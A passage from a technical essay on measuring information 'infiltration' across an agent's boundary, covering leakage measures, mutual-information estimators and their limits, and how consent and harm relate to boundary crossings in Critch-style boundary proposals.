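The one-guess measure can also miss a leak. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a test for a cancer that one person in 125 has. The test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people, so a patient with a positive result has only a 9% chance of having cancer. The best single guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the test has a min-entropy leakage of zero, even though its Shannon leakage is 0.023 bits.

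Anyone who has taken such a test knows that it reveals something. Alvim and colleagues capture this with g-leakage, in which a gain function g(w,x) gives the adversary's reward, usually between 0 and 1, for making guess w when the truth is x. Before the observation, the adversary's best expected gain is

V_g = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w,x)

After seeing the test result, the adversary makes the guess with the highest expected gain, and we average those gains over the possible results. The g-leakage is log₂ of the ratio of this average to the expected gain before the test. If g is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for any other, this is min-entropy leakage. An insurer looking for sick people might instead gain 1 for correctly identifying a cancer patient and 1/124 for correctly identifying a healthy person. The test then multiplies the insurer's expected gain by 1.83, which is a g-leakage of 0.87 bits.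 The same test therefore leaks 0, 0.02 or 0.87 bits, depending on who reads the result and why.

The ratio can mislead too. In another of their examples, 1,000 users each have a random 10-bit password, and a program reveals the password of one user chosen at random. An adversary who needs the whole list improves the chance of guessing it from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless. An adversary who needs any one password goes from a chance of about one in a thousand to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits. The difference between the probabilities distinguishes these cases, but it misses other distinctions. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 seems more serious than a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, though the difference is 0.3 in both cases. Alvim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

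They also show that Shannon's measure is a case of g-leakage, if leakage is measured as a difference and losses can be unlimited. The adversary assigns a probability to every possible state and scores the logarithm of the probability it gave the true one. Infiltration is then how much the adversary's average score improves when it sees the environment as well as V, A and P. This score treats every state of the cell alike, dead or alive, which explains why the room's temperature counts as more infiltration than the poison.

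A theory of guessing secrets fits exfiltration directly. In infiltration, the adversary wants to bring about a state, so the natural counterpart replaces the guess with the adversary's choice of environment and the reward with the harm done. If death counts as 1 and everything else as 0, an adversary who controls the pond can raise the expected harm per step from one in a million to 1 by adding the poison. An adversary who can set the room's temperature to any of its eight levels can't raise the expected harm at all. This ranks the two leaks correctly, but only because someone chose to count death as the only harm.

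### The worst case over inputs

The poison had a low score because it is rare under φ. Channel capacity, the worst case over input distributions, doesn't depend on φ. Alvim and colleagues recommend it when the input probabilities are unknown. The poison's route has a capacity of 1 bit, because the cell's fate shows whether an intruder used the route. The temperature's route has a capacity of 3 bits. So capacity corrects for rarity but still ranks the harmless temperature leak above the lethal poison.

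Min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage over all input distributions, and it is easy to calculate. Write a table with a row for each input and a column for each output, where each cell holds the probability of the output given the input. Take the largest number in each column, add them up, and take log₂ of the sum. For the hole in the four-bit world that is open one time in ten, suppose that the receptors register 0. The table is

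| | Viscera become 0 | Viscera become 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment is 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Environment is 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The largest numbers are 1 and 0.1, so the min-capacity is log₂(1.1), or 0.14 bits. Alvim and colleagues cite a theorem that min-capacity is an upper limit on g-leakage for every input distribution and every gain function between 0 and 1. So no adversary with such a gain function can use this hole to multiply their expected gain by more than 1.1 in a single step.

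The same sum also limits how far somebody outside can steer the cell. The probability that the cell dies in one environment plus the probability that it survives in another can't exceed the sum of the column maxima, so the two probabilities of death differ by at most that sum minus one. The same bound holds for any other outcome. Through this hole, changing the environment can shift the probability of any outcome by at most 0.1 per step, and changing it from 0 to 1 reaches that limit.

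This gives a limit in bits that protects against every harm without naming any. If min-capacity stays below 0.0000014 bits per step, no intruder can change the chance of death, or of anything else, by more than one in a million per step. But exceeding the limit shows only that a closer look is needed. The room's temperature exceeds it about two million times over, and most of the heat, sound and gravity that pass through a body would exceed it too.

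Capacity has another advantage for exfiltration, because nobody knows what future adversaries will want. Alvim and colleagues point out that someone's favourite dish may be harmless to reveal until a medical study links diet to disease. They prove that a leak's capacity also limits what it can reveal about any other secret, whatever correlations someone later discovers. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) generalises this kind of guarantee with a measure called maximal g-leakage, in which the adversary tries to guess a variable the analyst doesn't know in advance.

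The worst case can be hard to compute, however. Measuring flow by a difference instead of a ratio requires finding the largest possible rise in the chance of a correct guess. Alvim and colleagues prove that deciding whether this rise reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, even when the whole table of probabilities is known.

### Tolerances in the search for agents

Finding a boundary also requires a threshold. In December 2025 a researcher published a program that looks for agents in unlabelled recordings of a simulated world. Because every physical boundary leaks, the program requires only an approximate Markov blanket, in which the information that inside and outside still share, given the blanket, is at most a tolerance ε.

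The program discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest into clusters that share information. It then tests whether each cluster has a blanket up to ε. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer, larger clusters. Once the tests pass, it sorts each cluster's variables into perceptions, actions and internal states.

In the simulations, several simple machines shared an environment. Machines that interacted or used the same resources quickly merged into a single agent, because with a low ε the program couldn't treat them as independent. Machines that behaved identically also merged. For example, solar panels in different places merged because they all responded to the sun in the same way, although nothing passed between them.

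The first kind of merging can be avoided. If two agents affect each other only through their actions and perceptions, Critch's formula gives zero infiltration for both. The program sorts variables into actions and perceptions only after a cluster has passed the test, which may be part of why it couldn't keep such agents apart. But a search that used Critch's formula with a low enough ε would still merge two agents with a real leak between them.

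That would be a serious flaw in a rule meant to protect boundaries. Suppose a search with a tolerance of 0.05 bits monitors the four-bit system while somebody widens the hole in it. As long as the hole is open less than about one time in ten, the system passes as a separate agent with a small leak. If the hole is open more often, the test fails and the search combines the system with its surroundings. The worst breaches would then never count as violations, because the search would no longer list the breached system as an agent.

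To avoid this, one would have to find the boundary from records made before the suspected breach and keep it fixed while measuring what crosses it. The tolerance used to find the boundary and the threshold for a violation are then separate numbers. The researcher proposes choosing ε by how well it lets one predict the inside from the outside, which is sensible for finding a boundary but has no connection with harm.

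### What a threshold would have to specify

A limit in bits can still work as an alarm. Suppose a software function's input can carry at most 6 bits and its output carries 8. At least two bits must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from memory that the function shouldn't read. Programmers have proposed using this check to detect bugs such as Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read the memory of web servers. Infiltration similarly measures the information that the permitted inputs don't explain. An unexplained flow of any size is a reason to investigate.

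To call a flow a violation, a defensible threshold would have to state at least:

- the variables that make up the boundary, and the length of a time step;
- the inputs it covers, and whether they count by how often they occur or by the worst case;
- the period over which leaks add up;
- the baseline against which it measures them;
- the outcomes that matter, how much each one matters, and whether the limit applies to the ratio, the difference or both.

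For a cell, the rule might be that nobody may raise its chance of dying within a day by more than one in a million, compared with doing nothing, by any route that bypasses its receptors. This rule isn't stated in bits, though one could prove compliance by showing that every such route has a small enough min-capacity. Anyone who measures the flow from data also has to allow for sampling error.

Different adversaries need different rules, and software security practice has moved the same way. In *NIFuzz*, Blackwell, Becker and Clark (2025) estimate leaks in programs with three measures, including conditional mutual information, so that an engineer can judge a program against different threats. They warn that programmers often play down information leaks, even though a leak can defeat defences such as hiding where a program's code sits in memory.

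The last item on the list is the hardest for Critch's project, because very different agents might agree on what crosses a boundary but not on which outcomes matter. His definition suggests a way to judge harm. The boundary and viscera make decisions that keep their decision rule accurate, so one could count an outcome as harmful to the extent that it makes the rule inaccurate. This test would count the poison as harmful but not the room's temperature, without requiring us to know what the cell prefers.

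This candidate is too narrow for people. A drug that causes a day of pain, or a scanner that reads one private thought, may leave a person's way of deciding intact, and the candidate would then count neither as harmful. It also still requires a threshold, because no real system follows any rule exactly. Critch asks that a system's decisions not damage its rule's validity "too badly", so someone would have to choose how much error in the rule's description of the system is too much.

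## Estimating infiltration from data

So far we have computed infiltration only in worlds whose rules we knew in advance. A biologist studying a real cell has only a record of N steps. A limit on infiltration is useful only if the biologist can tell from that record whether the cell exceeds it. Some estimation methods report leaks through intact boundaries, and others miss large holes.

### Counting

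The simplest method replaces each probability in the formula with its frequency in the record, which statisticians call the plug-in estimate. Take 1,000 steps of the four-bit world with a hole that is open one time in ten, and sort them into eight groups by the values of V, A and P. Each group holds 125 records on average. In a typical group with P = 0, the environment is 1 in 62 records, and in 6 of those the viscera become 1. In all the other records they become 0. The estimate for this group is

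H(6/125) − (62/125) · H(6/62) = 0.050 bits

which is close to the true value of 0.052. Estimates from whole records of this length would typically miss the truth by about 0.007 bits.

The four-bit world suits this method unusually well because the viscera have no randomness of their own. With the hole closed, V′ always equals P and the estimate is exactly zero. Suppose instead that the value reaching the viscera flips with probability 0.1, for reasons unrelated to the outside. Even with an intact boundary, about 12 of the 125 records in a group now show a flip. If 8 of them fall where E is 1 and 4 where E is 0, the plug-in estimate includes that chance imbalance as dependence. The estimate for a group can't be negative, so these errors add up across groups instead of cancelling.

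When E has no effect, 2N ln 2 times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, and the mean of that distribution is its number of degrees of freedom. With binary E and V′, there is one degree of freedom per group. The average upward error is therefore

bias ≈ (number of conditioning states) / (2N ln 2) bits

For 8 states and 1,000 records, the bias is 0.006 bits. That is small next to the 0.052 bits that leak into noiseless viscera, but infiltration into the noisy viscera through the same hole is 0.010 bits. If the analyst records three more bits of the viscera, unrelated to the leak, the records split into 64 groups of about 16, and the bias rises to 0.046 bits.

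A permutation test can show whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the recorded values of E within each group and recomputes the estimate. Shuffling destroys any link between E and V′ but keeps their links with V, A and P. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an estimate as large as the real one, that is evidence of a leak. The average estimate over the shuffles also estimates the bias, which the analyst can subtract.

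The table applies this to the noisy viscera with 1,000 records, using large-sample approximations. The true infiltration is 0 with the boundary intact and 0.010 bits with the hole.

| Conditioning states | Average estimate, intact | Average estimate, with hole | Chance that the test detects the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.015 | About 3 in 4 |
| 64 | 0.046 | 0.056 | About 3 in 10 |

The test's 5% error rate is exact for independent records, such as one step from each of 1,000 separate cells, but only approximate for successive steps of a single history.

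With many more conditioning bits, the estimate becomes too low instead of too high. Twenty evenly distributed bits make about a million groups, so among 1,000 records the expected number of pairs sharing a group is less than one. A group with a single record shows no variation, so the estimate is close to zero however large the hole is. The estimate can also be too low when opportunities for infiltration are rare. If the pond changes one step in a hundred and the hole is open one time in ten, noiseless viscera depart from P at one step in a thousand. A record of 1,000 steps then has a 37% chance of containing no such step, in which case the estimate is exactly zero.

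### Nearest neighbours

Temperatures and concentrations vary continuously, so no two records have exactly the same V, A and P, and we can't group matching records and count within each group. The usual remedy is to compare records that are close together, a method Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published in 2004 for plain mutual information.

Suppose 100 records resemble a given one in V, A and P. Of these, 20 also resemble it in the system's next state, and 25 also resemble it in the environment. If the environment adds no information about the next state, about a quarter of the 20, or 5, should resemble it in both. If 10 do, that next state is twice as likely when the environment is similar, which counts as one bit. The method averages the number of bits over all records. It fixes the number of close neighbours and lets the distance vary, so neighbourhoods are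 small where data are plentiful and larger where they are sparse.

This stops working when there are many variables. If 1,000 points are spread evenly along one dimension, the nearest ten cover 1% of the range. In ten dimensions, a cube that holds ten points spans 63% of the range of every variable, so a cell's "neighbours" would include cells in quite different conditions.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared three families of estimators on data with known mutual information. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than neural networks trained to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, and they needed far less computing. On raw images, the nearest-neighbour methods didn't finish within the time limit.

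### Neural networks

Several newer methods turn the estimate into a task for a neural network. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) trains a network f to give high scores to real pairs (x, y) and low scores to shuffled pairs, in which y comes from a different record. It relies on an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan:

I(X;Y) ≥ (average of f over real pairs) − ln(average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs)

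The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The inequality holds for every f, so if the averages are exact, training can raise the right-hand side towards the true value but never above it.

The averages come from samples, however, and the second one can depend almost entirely on rare shuffled pairs with very high scores. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, worked out the consequence for a close relative of MINE called NWJ. Even if the network is perfect, the variance of the estimate from n samples is at least

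(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true value in nats. For MINE the same bound holds in the limit of many samples. A leak of 0.052 bits causes no difficulty. For a needle that delivers 20 bits, 1,000 samples give NWJ a standard deviation of at least 47 bits.

InfoNCE, also known as contrastive predictive coding, avoids the high variance, but its estimate cannot exceed log₂ K bits, where K is the number of (x, y) pairs in a batch. The network learns to identify which of the K values of y belongs to each x, and the estimate reaches this ceiling when the matching is perfect. With a batch of 64, the ceiling is 6 bits. Raising it by one bit requires doubling the batch, which quadruples the number of comparisons.

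A ceiling of 6 bits seems harmless when most leaks in the examples are well under one bit. But infiltration is a conditional quantity, and a simple way to get it from these methods is to subtract:

infiltration = I((V′,A′) ; (V,A,P,E)) − I((V′,A′) ; (V,A,P))

A system's next state usually shares a great deal of information with its present state, so both terms can be large even when their difference is small. Suppose the second term is 20 bits and a leak raises the first to 25. InfoNCE with a batch of 64 returns at most 6 bits for each term, so if both estimates reach that ceiling, the measured infiltration is zero instead of 5 bits. Also, although each estimate is a lower bound, their difference can be above or below the true infiltration.

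One could instead apply MINE's inequality to infiltration directly. In the shuffled records, E must follow its correct distribution given V, A and P. If V, A and P are discrete, shuffling E among records that share the same values of all three achieves this. If they are continuous, the analyst has to learn that distribution first, and errors in the learned distribution can push the result above the true value.

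Estimators of directed information and transfer entropy face the same choice. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) describes DINE (Directed Information Neural Estimator), which takes the difference of two Donsker–Varadhan estimates. One measures how far the next value of Y, given the past of both series, departs from a fixed reference distribution. The other does the same with only the past of Y. *Data-Driven Optimization of Directed Information over Discrete Alphabets* (2023) gives the two terms in full. DINE uses recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from step to step, so it doesn't need a fixed length of history. It converges to the true value as the record grows, but Tsur and colleagues note that there is no guarantee for a finite record. *TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) replaces the recurrent networks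 with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and estimates transfer entropy for processes whose statistics don't change over time.

### Diffusion models and recent benchmarks

*TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2025) instead uses diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. It adds random noise to the target's next value and trains a network to remove the noise, sometimes with the source's past as an input and sometimes without. If that input helps, the source carries information about the target. The squared difference between the network's two outputs, summed over all noise levels with suitable weights, gives the transfer entropy. This estimate can't be negative, because it is a sum of squares, and it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

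In their tests on simulated systems with up to 10,000 samples, TENDE stayed close to the known value when they added irrelevant variables, while TREET varied widely and sometimes turned negative. They then analysed a recording of a sleeping patient's heart and breathing, apparently the one that Schreiber used in 2000. They found two to three times more transfer from breathing to heart than the reverse and described this as agreeing with earlier work, but Schreiber had reported more transfer from heart to breathing. The two analyses use different histories and estimators, so the difference doesn't imply an error in either. But if the heart were the inside of a system and breathing its environment, the two analyses would give opposite answers about whether more information leaks in or out.

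TENDE needs a new network for every length of history. *ATEMPO* (Andrews, Kontras and colleagues, 2026) trains a single network on many history lengths, with the position in the recording as an additional input. One fit replaces 18, and the average error across simulated systems was 8.3% of the true value. Comparing successive lengths shows the delay at which the source's information arrives. This would help with slow leaks, such as the coins that take two steps to pass through a cell wall. The method handles only one source and one target, though, so measuring infiltration would require always giving the network P as an input.

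The comparison by Foresti and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TENDE, is more cautious about diffusion methods. They found no method that was best in every case, though diffusion methods did best when mutual information was high. In one test with 64 dimensions and a true value of 128 nats, diffusion methods estimated about 100 nats when the data had a bell-curve distribution, but only about 50 when the same dependence linked uniformly distributed variables. They also tended to overestimate when there were few samples. On pairs of unrelated images of handwritten digits, where the true value is zero, the diffusion method returned about 0.06 nats (0.09 bits), which is more than the infiltration through the hole in the four-bit world. MINE returned zero on the same images.

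Song and Ermon had already found a similar pattern with simple consistency checks. For example, an estimate should be zero for independent variables and should double for two independent copies of the data placed side by side. On images, no method they tried passed every check. Methods that model the full distributions failed when the true value was low, and methods that score pairs failed when it was high.

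Estimators have improved mainly for large values of mutual information. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) corrects InfoNCE so that its estimates track true values from 2 to 10 bits with a batch of 64, where the original could not exceed 6 bits. But the smallest value in that benchmark is about forty times the leak in the four-bit world, and like the 2026 comparison, it tests plain rather than conditional mutual information. I know of no benchmark for small leaks past a large, well-measured boundary, which is the case that matters here.

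Foresti and colleagues also recommend compressing complicated data before estimation, since neural methods that did badly on raw images did almost perfectly on compressed ones. This needs care when estimating infiltration, because compressing P can create an apparent leak, just as leaving a whole sense out of P does. If a summary of what someone sees leaves out the colours, their reaction to a red light looks like infiltration. Compressing the environment or the system's next state can only hide a leak.

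### What no test can guarantee

Better methods alone cannot remove the difficulty with continuous data. Suppose a test of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which they are independent given Z. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that the test then detects any actual dependence at most 5% of the time, no matter how many samples it gets, so it does no better than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

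For a boundary, X is the next state of the system, Y is the environment and Z is (V,A,P). If the tenth decimal place of P records the state of the environment and the viscera respond to that digit, all of the environment's influence arrives through perception and infiltration is zero. To rule out every arrangement of this sort, a test would have to detect any possible code in the fine detail of P, which is impossible with a finite record. The data therefore may not distinguish a needle, which affects the viscera directly, from an extremely subtle sense.

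There are three ways out, and each relies on knowing something about the system:

- If V, A and P take only a few discrete values, one can test within each group, as in the four-bit world.
- If the analyst knows how the environment is distributed for each V, A and P, a valid test with real power exists.
- If the dependence on Z is smooth enough to learn, one can predict X from Z and Y from Z and check whether the two prediction errors vary together. This is the generalised covariance measure that Shah and Peters propose.

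The third option can miss infiltration entirely. With the hole that flips the interior whenever the environment is 1, the errors in predicting V′ and E always have the same sign when V is 0 and opposite signs when V is 1. Overall, the errors are uncorrelated, so the test finds nothing although infiltration is a full bit.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on measuring large flows. Take any method that, for every distribution, gives a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time. With N ≥ 50 samples from any distribution, the bound it gives is at most

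2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time. That is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. To guarantee that a flow exceeds 100 bits, one would need about 90 trillion samples.

The proof replaces the many rare outcomes of a distribution with a limited number of equally likely ones. As long as no rare outcome appears twice in the sample, nobody can tell the original from the replacement, and the replacement has low entropy. The limit also applies to infiltration, because infiltration can't exceed the mutual information between the next state and V, A, P and E together. Any guaranteed lower bound on infiltration is therefore also a guaranteed lower bound on that mutual information.

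### Proving that a boundary is intact

Lower bounds can show that a small hole exists despite the 27-bit and InfoNCE ceilings. But a protector usually wants to show that there is no hole, or only a tiny one, and this requires an upper bound, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount of infiltration.

No upper bound estimated from a finite record can hold for every system. Suppose a hole has a one in 1,000 chance of opening at each step, independently of other steps, and writes 1,000 random bits from the environment into the viscera when it opens. Infiltration averages one bit per step, but a record of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no openings. If the hole wrote a million bits each time, infiltration would average 1,000 bits per step, but the chance of recording no openings would still be 37%.

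An upper bound becomes possible once we know how much the system can hold. Suppose 1,000 independent records of the noiseless four-bit world all follow the rule that V′ = P and A′ = V. With 95% confidence, the system then departs from this rule at most 0.3% of the time. The next state has only three other possible values, so infiltration is at most

H(0.003) + 0.003 × log₂ 3 = 0.034 bits

For a system whose inside holds 1,000 bits, the same clean record proves only that infiltration is below about 3 bits.

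The same reasoning works for rules that are only roughly right. Infiltration can't exceed the uncertainty that remains about a discrete next state once V, A and P are known, and no decision rule can have a lower average surprise than that uncertainty. So the average surprise of any decision rule, measured on records that weren't used to fit it, is an upper bound on infiltration. McAllester and Stratos show that such averages are easy to measure. If the rule never assigns a probability below one in a thousand, a million independent records are enough to estimate its average surprise to within 0.02 bits with 99% confidence.

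This bound can be loose because it counts the system's own noise as a possible leak. In the noisy version of the four-bit world, the best rule has an average surprise of 0.47 bits even with the boundary intact. Tightening the bound requires showing that some of the randomness is real. The same limit applies here, because guaranteed lower bounds on entropy also grow only with the logarithm of N. Suppose the interior flips whenever a cipher applied to the state of the pond produces a 1. Infiltration is a full bit, but the flips look like noise to anyone who doesn't know the cipher. McAllester and Stratos compare a lower bound on entropy to a proof that no superintelligent model could predict the data better, which helps explain why such bounds are so hard to prove.

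One can still estimate the difference without a guarantee. The analyst fits one decision rule that uses V, A and P and a second model that also uses E, then compares their average surprise on new records. For Gaussian variables, this reduces to the Granger formula. McAllester and Stratos tested the unconditional version on pairs of simulated variables that shared 153 bits of information. The method estimated 150 bits, while MINE estimated 50 and InfoNCE 7, even though the researchers had tuned every method using the correct answer. On shuffled news articles, which share no information, the method estimated −2.4 bits. For infiltration, the estimate is too low if the second model fails to use E, and too high if the decision rule fails to fully use V, A and P.

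Recorded data alone can therefore certify a boundary only if the system is small and nearly deterministic. Otherwise, certification also requires some knowledge of the mechanism, for example from a physical limit on what a membrane can pass or from inspecting how a noise source works.

### Continuous systems without noise

Infiltration can also be infinite. Let the four variables be real numbers, let E be a fresh draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and let

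V′ = (1 − e)P + eE

If e is zero, infiltration is zero. If e is anything else, even one billionth, someone who knows P and V′ can solve the equation for E exactly. An exact real number contains infinitely many bits, so infiltration is infinite. The same is true of almost any smooth deterministic system that its surroundings affect directly, however weakly.

Noise makes the value finite. If the viscera also have random noise with standard deviation σ, infiltration is ½ log₂(1 + e²/σ²). For e = 0.1 this gives:

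| Noise in the viscera (σ) | Infiltration in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | 6.6 |
| 0 | Infinite |

The leak is the same in every row. But once the noise is much smaller than e, each further tenfold reduction in noise adds about 3.3 bits, so less noisy systems appear to have worse boundaries.

An estimate from recorded data will be finite, but its value depends largely on the number of samples and the rounding. For two Gaussian variables, mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats, where ρ is their correlation. Foresti and colleagues point out that a correlation of 0.999999 corresponds to 6.56 nats, and that an error of one millionth in ρ, about the precision of single-precision arithmetic, is then enough to make the result meaningless. Many estimators in their tests levelled off near 6.56 nats.

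One solution is to fix the precision at which differences inside the system matter and add noise of that size, though this is another choice that needs justification. Another is to measure description error in something other than bits. Critch's alternative measure, the Wasserstein distance, remains finite here. The rule that V′ = (1 − e)P is off by 0.08 on average when e is 0.1, and by less than a billionth when e is one billionth.

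### Simulated systems

When the system is a simulation, most of these problems disappear, because the analyst can intervene instead of waiting for informative events. The analyst saves the complete state and runs one step from it twice with the same random numbers, once with the original E and once with only E changed. If the two runs end with different viscera or actions, the boundary leaks, and no statistics are needed. For the hole that is open one time in ten, each pair of runs has a 10% chance of showing the difference, so the chance that 100 pairs all miss it is about 1 in 38,000.

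The analyst also chooses how E varies, so the distribution of E given V, A and P is known exactly. This is one of the conditions that make conditional independence testable, even for continuous variables. Averaging the result over the chosen environments gives the interventional flow, which, unlike infiltration, doesn't shrink when the pond is steady.

If k pairs of runs show no difference, one can conclude only that the probability of a difference in a pair drawn the same way is below about 3/k, with 95% confidence. A program that reacts to a single secret 64-bit input would pass any feasible number of random trials. The four-bit world has only 16 states, so one can check them all. For a larger program, the only complete check is a proof from its code, of the kind that noninterference requires. A simulation of a cell may also omit a hole that the real cell has.

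## Wanted crossings and harm through permitted channels

Even a perfect measurement of infiltration would not always show whether an influence is harmful. A surgeon's blade and a vaccine bypass the patient's senses, so they count as infiltration even when the patient wants them. An advertisement that persuades someone to take on ruinous debt enters through the eyes and ears, so its infiltration is zero.

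### The same bits for a vaccine and a poison

*Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) describes a bacterium's membrane as keeping toxins and pathogens out and energy in, and treats low infiltration as a sign that nothing has pierced the membrane. But a working membrane lets in the right substances, and infiltration measures only how many bits get past the senses.

Suppose a patient is unconscious, and each minute there is a 1% chance that somebody comes in and gives them an injection. One bit describes the patient's internal state, 0 before the injection and 1 from then on. Infiltration is H(0.01) = 0.081 bits per minute until the injection, and its total averages 8.1 bits, the entropy of the injection's timing. The calculation is the same whether the syringe holds a vaccine, so that 1 means "immune", or a poison, so that 1 means "dead".

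This holds for any example, because of the form of the measure. Written out in full, conditional mutual information is

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂( p(x,y|z) / (p(x|z) p(y|z)) )

The states x, y and z serve only to match up the probabilities. Renaming the states one-to-one only reorders the terms of the sum, so its value doesn't change. This also holds for transfer entropy, directed information, Ay and Polani's interventional flow and channel capacity, since they all depend only on probabilities.

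G-leakage and the Wasserstein distance are exceptions, because g-leakage also needs a gain function and the Wasserstein distance needs a distance between states. Someone has to choose these, and the obvious distance may have little to do with harm. For example, a small change in the heart's chemistry can kill, while a large meal changes the body's chemistry much more and does no damage.

A fuller description of the patient can distinguish the vaccine from the poison, because the immune patient keeps acting while the dead one never acts again, and no renaming turns one history into the other. But this difference appears only after the injection, which delivers the same number of bits in both cases, so a limit on infiltration can't permit the vaccine and forbid the poison.

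Sometimes an acceptable crossing and a violation involve the same substance in different quantities. In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Evan Miyazono asks which toxins you can feed someone, and how much, before it counts as a violation. His examples are the carbon dioxide in your breath, a little ethanol and a lot of ethanol, and he finds it hard to think of a single rule that covers them all.

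### Crossings that the other party chooses

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch judges whether a crossing is a violation by looking at who made the decision. He imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open its boundary to exchange DNA. If Alex does this in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule also leads Bailey to open, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

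Critch gives no formula for this, but we can build one in the four-bit world. Let A = 1 mean that the system holds its boundary open. When A is 1, the viscera copy the environment directly, and when A is 0, they copy P as usual. Infiltration is one bit at the open steps and zero at the others, so it averages half a bit. This world passes a test in the spirit of Critch's answer, which would ignore infiltration while A is 1 and forbid it while A is 0.

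Suppose instead that the boundary gives way whenever A is 0. The original world is like a surgeon who operates only on patients who say yes, and the altered world is like an attacker who cuts only people who say no. Infiltration again averages half a bit. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns one world into the other, so no measure that depends only on probabilities can distinguish them. The test distinguishes them only because someone has specified which value of A means yes.

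Knowing what "yes" means still isn't enough, because people can agree without properly consenting. Critch cites the Belmont Report, the American ethical guidelines for research on human subjects, as a direct statement of how a powerful non-human institution (science) should treat people. The Belmont Report divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Critch's condition requires only that the person's own rule made the decision. Someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber has seen the gun through P and decided in their usual way, so the condition allows the robbery. It also allows a doctor to rely on a form the patient signed without understanding.

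Surgery under anaesthetic causes a different problem, because the patient agrees beforehand and makes no decisions during the operation. A test that works one step at a time must get the permission from the patient's memory, which is part of V, or from the signed form. But the form is part of E, which a decision rule may not use.

A patient who lets a surgeon remove a tumour has not agreed to lose a healthy kidney, but a test that ignores everything that happens while the boundary is open would ignore that loss too. One could compare the result with what the patient expected. If the patient gave losing a kidney one chance in a thousand, losing it is a surprise of about 10 bits. But this doesn't distinguish harm from benefit, because if the operation also cured an unrelated illness, and the patient had given that the same chance, the cure would be equally surprising.

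The outcome also depends on how broadly one defines the decision rule. Bailey may behave differently with new DNA. A rule that treats the DNA as part of V and takes it as an input can stay accurate after the exchange, while a rule with the old DNA built into its parameters becomes wrong. But a rule can be too broad to register harm. Suppose a rule describes how a living cell behaves and adds that dead cells stay dead. If the dead cell stays sealed, this rule has no description error after the death, so it fits well over a long enough period, however the cell died. Critch's family of rules would have to exclude it, which requires deciding in advance that staying dead doesn't count as making decisions.

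### Boundary protocols

In his dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple's example of a wanted crossing is a patient who agrees to let a surgeon remove a cancerous tumour. A machine that protected every boundary would stop the operation, and the patient couldn't override it. Dalrymple therefore considers Critch's idea of boundary protocols strictly better than the present definition, if it works out. He didn't see how to formalise the protocols himself, so he wanted to find out whether Critch could show how, perhaps with help from others at a planned workshop.

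A protocol would at least have to record who may open a boundary, to whom, for what purpose and until when, and how they can withdraw permission. Programmers write such permissions into their code when they endorse outside data, but a machine that protects people would have to recognise permission in speech, gestures and habits. People also give permission without anyone recording it, as when a guest comes to dinner and eats the host's food.

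The protocol would also have to settle who can give permission, and for what. Miyazono asks when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia always violates one. He suggests that where several boundaries are possible, people may have to choose one by preference, and that a protective system could follow the boundaries that local law already protects. That would make the system easier to deploy, because nobody would have to change the law to fit the theory. But laws vary between countries, and Critch wanted a concept that very different agents could agree on.

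### Violating and dissolving a boundary

Lakin separates acts that violate a boundary from acts that dissolve it. Injecting harmless saline into someone's arm, stealing an object from their house and entering a closed country illegally are violations. Injecting a deadly poison, burning down the house and overthrowing the government dissolve the boundary, because they destroy its owner's capacity to be in charge of it. He thinks preventing dissolution is more important than preventing violation.

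This distinction does have a counterpart in information theory. In the world where A = 1 opens the boundary, the viscera control through A whether the outside gets in. This route has a capacity of one bit per step. Saline leaves the capacity at one bit, while poison reduces it to zero because a dead system's actions no longer respond to anything inside it. Relabelling doesn't rule out this measure, because the measure compares what the system can do before and after the event instead of counting the bits that came in.

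One commenter on the distinction pointed out that repeated violations can amount to dissolution. Someone forced to have several harmless injections a day may stay healthy yet have almost no say over their own body. Measuring a capacity on a single evening could miss this, so the measurement would have to cover the whole period of the injections.

The table applies infiltration, Critch's condition and Lakin's distinction to five events.

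| Event | Does it cause infiltration? | Did the person's own rule decide on it? | Does the person still control the boundary afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery that the patient agreed to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saline injected into a sleeper | Yes | No | Yes |
| Poison injected into a sleeper | Yes | No | No |
| A lethal injection that a dying patient requested | Yes | Yes | No |
| A wallet handed to an armed robber | No | Yes | Yes |

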